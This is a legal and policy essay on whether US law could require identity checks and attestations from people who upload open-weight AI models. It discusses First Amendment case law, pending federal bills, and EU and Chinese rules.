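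The answer may depend on the model. Rozenshtein's argument seems strong for a compressed copy, or for a model whose uploader ran a standard tool to remove its refusals. Both resemble the DVD program, since people download them to use them. The argument is weaker for a model that somebody in China has retrained to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings, because the purpose of the retraining is to change what the model says. A law that covered all these uploads would also have to survive a challenge from the person who retrained that model.

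### Does an uploader have a right to stay anonymous?

In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects an author's decision to remain anonymous. It struck down an Ohio law that required a name and address on campaign literature. The state had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 under that law for handing out leaflets against a proposed school tax in 1988, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The Court noted that Ohio could punish fraud and libel directly.

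A rule that made uploaders display their legal names would be open to challenge under *McIntyre* if weights count as speech, though few models are as central to political debate as McIntyre's leaflets were. A confidential check would be easier to defend. Colorado once required people who collected signatures for ballot petitions to wear a name badge and to file a signed affidavit with their name and address. In *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), the Supreme Court struck down the badge requirement. An appeals court had upheld the affidavit, and the justices contrasted it favourably with the badge because signature-gatherers filed it after they had finished talking to voters. The affidavit is a fairly close parallel for uploads because it combined a name with a signed statement, but an uploader would have to file before publishing.

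A disclosure rule can be unconstitutional even if the government promises to keep the names confidential. California used to require charities to give the state's attorney general the names of their major donors, to help detect fraud. The state was supposed to keep the lists private, but nearly 2,000 of them ended up on its website. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck the requirement down, six to three. The Court required a substantial relation between the disclosure and an important government interest, and a rule "narrowly tailored" to that interest. California's rule failed because the state collected donors' names from tens of thousands of charities, hardly ever used them, and could have asked for a particular charity's list once it had a reason to investigate.

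A law that made hubs identify all uploaders in case one of them later caused harm would look much like California's. It would be easier to defend if it covered only capable models and if the government could show that the names are useful, but nobody seems to have measured whether identity checks reduce abuse on a hub. The government has one argument that California lacked. Investigators can always go back to a charity with questions because it has a registered address, but an anonymous uploader may be impossible to find if nobody recorded their name at the start. Escrow would also be easier to defend than a government list, because officials would see a name only after a judge had found a reason.

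### What the age-verification ruling changes

In June 2025 the Supreme Court made online identity checks easier to defend. Texas had required websites on which more than a third of the material was sexual and harmful to minors to verify that visitors were adults, for example with government identification. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Court upheld the law by six votes to three. It applied intermediate scrutiny, a much easier test to meet than the strict scrutiny it had applied to a federal law on the same subject two decades earlier. The Court reasoned that states may keep such material from children and that an age check is an ordinary way to do it, so the burden on adults is incidental.

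After *Paxton*, uploaders can no longer argue that any law requiring identification online is presumptively invalid. But the ruling only partly applies to uploads. The Texas law requires checks on readers, while an upload rule would require checks on authors, for whom *McIntyre* is still good law. The Court also relied on children having no right to see the material the Texas law covers, and it has never recognised a comparable category of weights that some people may not publish.

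The two checks also differ in the records they require. An age check only has to establish that a visitor is over 18, and Texas barred sites from keeping the identifying information. An identity check on uploaders is meant to let someone find them later, so someone has to keep their names.

*Paxton* may matter most if a court decides that an upload rule targets what weights do. The court would then apply intermediate scrutiny even without *Paxton*, as the court in *Corley* did, and *Paxton* shows that the current Supreme Court does not make that test very hard for a law to pass.

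### What the government may make an uploader state

An attestation is speech even if weights aren't, because the uploader has to make statements in words. American law requires many statements, from nutrition labels to company accounts, and courts usually accept these requirements when a business has to give facts about its own product. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require a seller to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services, as long as the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome.

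*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) limits what a government may require people to say. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. Unlicensed clinics had to disclose that status in large type and in as many as 13 languages. The Supreme Court ruled against both requirements. It reasoned that the first notice was not about the clinics' own services and concerned a controversial subject. It found the second too burdensome, given that California had not shown that the harm it was meant to prevent existed.

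In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to technology companies. California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court found the requirement probably unconstitutional because it made companies take positions on contested political questions.

An attestation with precise factual fields is therefore safer in court and easier to check. "These files refused 304 of 320 requests" and "I have not tested refusals" are facts about the product, while "This model poses an acceptable risk" is an opinion that an uploader might not hold. A compulsory statement of intended uses falls between fact and opinion. A law could reduce this problem by requiring uploaders to disclose what data they trained on and how they have advertised the model.

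It is unclear whether these rules would apply to a hobbyist. *Zauderer* concerns commercial speech, and someone who gives a model away isn't selling anything. A court might therefore apply a stricter test to an attestation requirement for a hobbyist than to the same requirement for OpenAI. Hobbyists, whose false statements could do the least harm, could then have the strongest constitutional objection to making an attestation.

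Punishing lies is the easiest part of these requirements to defend. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about military medals, but the justices distinguished it from laws against perjury and lying to officials. SB 53's ban on false safety statements can be defended similarly when it applies to a material statement that the developer knew was false.

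### Licences with speech protections built in

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any regime that licenses them should include First Amendment protections without waiting for courts to decide. This is sensible because if a court later ruled that weights are speech, a law without protections might be struck down entirely, after companies and hubs had spent years complying with it. If the court ruled the other way, the protections would have taken some time and money, but they would still have protected uploaders from officials who wanted to block a model for its politics.

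The Supreme Court set out the
procedures a government must follow when it requires a licence for speech in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A cinema owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Court held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time, must go to court if it wants to stop the film, and must carry the burden of proof there. A judge must then decide promptly.

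These rules suit model weights less well than films. If a censor misses its deadline and a harmful film opens, a court can still stop later showings, but a dangerous model's weights can't be recalled once they are released. A deadline therefore protects the public only if the agency reviewing models has enough staff and computing power to meet it.

An upload rule can reduce the constitutional risk by leaving officials little to decide. For example, the hub's software could publish a model once the uploader has verified his identity and filled in every field, without any official judging the model's content. The risk rises if somebody can refuse permission because of the answers. Mark and Scher classify restrictions on the release of open models as an "administrative prior restraint", even though they doubt that the First Amendment protects weights. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s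 Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Court's rulings have left the federal government only "a narrow path" to regulating open-weight models.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals as of December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

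| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, from both parties | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Before release | Models must meet federal safety standards | Developers need approval | No binding federal standards |

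The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released it as a discussion draft on December 2. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, the bill would introduce safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. Hashim and colleagues add that the power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If weights are speech, the MONITOR Act is the most exposed to a prior-restraint challenge because it requires approval.

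All three bills are about companies that build models. Hashim and colleagues' comparison mentions no duty on hubs or on people who re-upload or fine-tune models. The original FRONTIER Act would cover open weights but still miss nearly every uploader. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it, so some of these details may have changed.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for "modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fits publishing weights quite well. The bill also lists releasing weights as an example of a change that can call for a new risk assessment.

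The count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so a frontier model modified to remove its refusals would seem to be a frontier model too. It is less clear whether the person who modified it counts as a "frontier developer". The definition covers someone who "has trained" such a model with that much computing power, and this person may have added only an hour's work to a model that someone else trained.

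The duties to publish a safety framework and hire a yearly auditor apply only to large frontier developers, so they hardly affect hobbyists. A large frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A hub that only hosts models isn't a developer, because it hasn't trained one. The regulator could raise these thresholds but not lower them.

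For the few companies it covers, the July bill contains most of the parts of an upload scheme. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a public registry of large developers that would disclose their beneficial owners. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, describes a transparency report that includes a model's intended uses, backed by civil and criminal penalties. The yearly audit is weaker because the developer chooses and may pay its own auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment there. The bill does bar the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other.

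Lying to the government is already a crime, so a developer who knowingly filed a false test result with the Commerce Department could be prosecuted even if the bill created no new offence. The new regulator would also be an obvious place for hubs to send reports, though it would have to be given that job.

Other drafts define developers more broadly. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, includes anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system and counts an open-source release as deployment. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball makes a person who fine-tunes a model the developer of the fine-tuned version. If GLM-5.3 were advanced enough, these definitions would cover both Audnai, whose derivatives of the model had their refusals removed, and the person who fine-tuned it on medical questions. If Congress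 combined these definitions with the FRONTIER Act's duties and dropped that act's revenue and spending thresholds, both would have to hire an auditor every year.

The Senate is also working on its own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators want to impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block releases, though companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Unlike the three bills above, the draft would override state AI laws.

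### What the EU already asks

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act requires four things of providers:

- technical documentation, including the results of evaluations, for regulators on request;
- information for companies that build products on the model;
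- a policy for complying with copyright law;
- a public summary of the training data.

Providers that publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with details of the model's architecture and use, are exempt from the first two requirements. The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of those models must also notify the European Commission, test their models (including with adversarial attacks), reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

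A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before putting a model on the market. The representative confirms that the provider has drawn up the documentation, keeps a copy for ten years along with the provider's contact details, and answers to the regulator. The representative acts much like a sponsor, and this requirement is the closest thing in current AI law to an identity check on someone who publishes a model. Open-source providers are also exempt from it, unless their model poses systemic risk.

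The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Giving the Commission misleading information is one of the grounds for a fine. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start imposing these fines in August 2026.

Few people who upload derivatives have any of these duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, somebody who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to take more than 10²⁵, which no hobbyist can afford, and removing refusals takes almost no computation. The guidelines also treat the developer who uploads a model as the provider, not the company that runs the repository. Article 30 of the Digital Services Act, which requires checks on traders,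 doesn't cover free uploads.

The same file can already be above one threshold and below another. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which is above the EU's threshold and below the July FRONTIER Act's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that countries and US states broadly agree on what rules for frontier AI should contain but disagree on definitions and scope.

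### What China requires

Chinese law is much stricter about identity. The Cybersecurity Law requires services that let people publish information to obtain their users' real identities and to refuse service to anyone who won't provide one. On its face, this covers Chinese model hubs, although the available guides to uploading on ModelScope don't mention the requirement. Chinese services often use a phone number to establish identity, because phone companies must identify their customers.

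Since July 2025 people in China have also been able to prove their identity to websites with a code from a voluntary government system, without having to give the website their name. This resembles escrow with the state as the agent, so the state could still identify somebody who had removed a model's political refusals.

China's main rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, focus more on services than on the release of model files. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public in China must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. The rules exclude developers who don't offer their technology to the public in China. They therefore don't seem to cover a Chinese company that publishes weights on Hugging Face for foreign users, though the company would need to comply before offering the same model as a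 chatbot to the public in China.

### The argument over open models in summer 2026

In July 2026, reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models set off a public argument. Nvidia organised an open letter supporting open weights, and many technology companies signed it. The letter argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition, give customers more control and make safeguards easier to develop. It also claimed that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and that targeted legal and commercial measures can deal with companies that train on a rival's outputs.

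Anthropic, which sells access to its models but keeps their weights private, had not called for a ban, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply saying so. He agreed with much of the letter and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing to stop attackers, who "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wanted mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, wherever they came from, and welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable ones entirely.

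Amodei disputed the letter's claims about safeguards and defenders. He thought that in biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence could take years to produce. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses the company, in its full headline, of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". That is unfair if the proposal is only to test models, but partly fair if a model must pass the test before release. The best open models would be the most likely to fail a test for dangerous abilities that users could unlock by removing a model's refusals. Both camps also have money at stake. Anthropic would gain from having fewer free competitors, while Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models and is trying to buy the largest hub.

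Hawley and Blumenthal's bill puts open-source releases into the same federal evaluation programme as closed ones, which is similar to Anthropic's position on scope. Neither Amodei's reply nor the arguments he attributes to the letter address who uploads a model. A requirement to test the original GLM-5.3 before release would leave open whether each derivative needs a new test, and who would have to arrange it.

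### A duty that did not fit volunteers

California's Digital Age Assurance Act is an example of an attestation duty that legislators wrote for large companies and defined broadly. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It requires operating system providers to ask for the user's age or date of birth when somebody sets up an account. The system then sends apps the user's age group. The law relies on what the account holder says and doesn't require anyone to show a document.

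Apple, Google and Microsoft can do this easily because they run the accounts and control the software. But the law defined a provider as anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" an operating system on a general-purpose device. This appeared to include the volunteers behind versions of Linux, many of which have no central accounts. Even if the volunteers added the question, their licences let anyone remove it and share the modified version. The penalties were up to $2,500 per affected child for negligence and $7,500 for intentional violations. California later narrowed the law for open-source software.

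A law on model uploads could easily make the same mistake. A duty to ensure that a model keeps refusing harmful requests would suit a company that runs the model as a service, but not someone who publishes its weights. If the law defined an uploader as anyone who makes a capable model available, it would also cover a university library that keeps an unchanged copy.

### Uploaders and hubs abroad

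How much a US law could do depends on where both the uploader and the hub are.

| Uploader | Hub | What a US law could do |
|---|---|---|
| In the US | American | Make the hub check, and punish either of them |
| Abroad | American | Make the hub check or refuse the upload; rarely punish the uploader |
| In the US | Foreign | Punish the uploader, if anyone can identify him |
| Abroad | Foreign | Restrict what people and companies in the US do with the model |

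The second row matters most at present, because Hugging Face is an American company and people all over the world publish on it. A US law could as easily require it to check a developer in Shenzhen as one in Chicago, at least if it can verify a Chinese document. The foreign uploader would probably have no constitutional objection of their own, because the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

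Americans who want a foreign uploader's model might have a First Amendment claim, however. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law under which the post office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court relied on the rights of the American recipients. Hugging Face could also object for itself, since the Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that platforms engage in speech when they select and arrange other people's content.

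The law would reach foreign uploaders only as long as they wanted to use an American site. South Korea's Constitutional Court raised this objection to the country's real-name law, saying that users were moving to foreign sites. Uploaders could move to ModelScope, and American officials can't inspect its records or fine it as they could Hugging Face. Export controls wouldn't solve this problem, because they restrict what leaves the country and have exempted published weights. Gomes notes that lawyers and government agencies have known about this exemption since January 2025 but haven't found a workable way to close it.

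The EU's approach reaches further in principle, because the AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A company that wants European customers has a reason to appoint a representative and respond to the regulator, but an anonymous uploader outside the EU has no European income to lose. The Act also exempts most of what such an uploader would publish.

When a foreigner publishes a model on a foreign site, a national government can mainly regulate its own residents, for example by banning business use of the model. A company with a legal department would comply, but an attacker would download the model anyway. Amodei concludes that testing would have to be global to be effective, with even the Chinese government taking part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-enabled biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. Such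 an agreement would need to cover hubs as well as developers, because otherwise a model that failed its test in one country could be uploaded in another.
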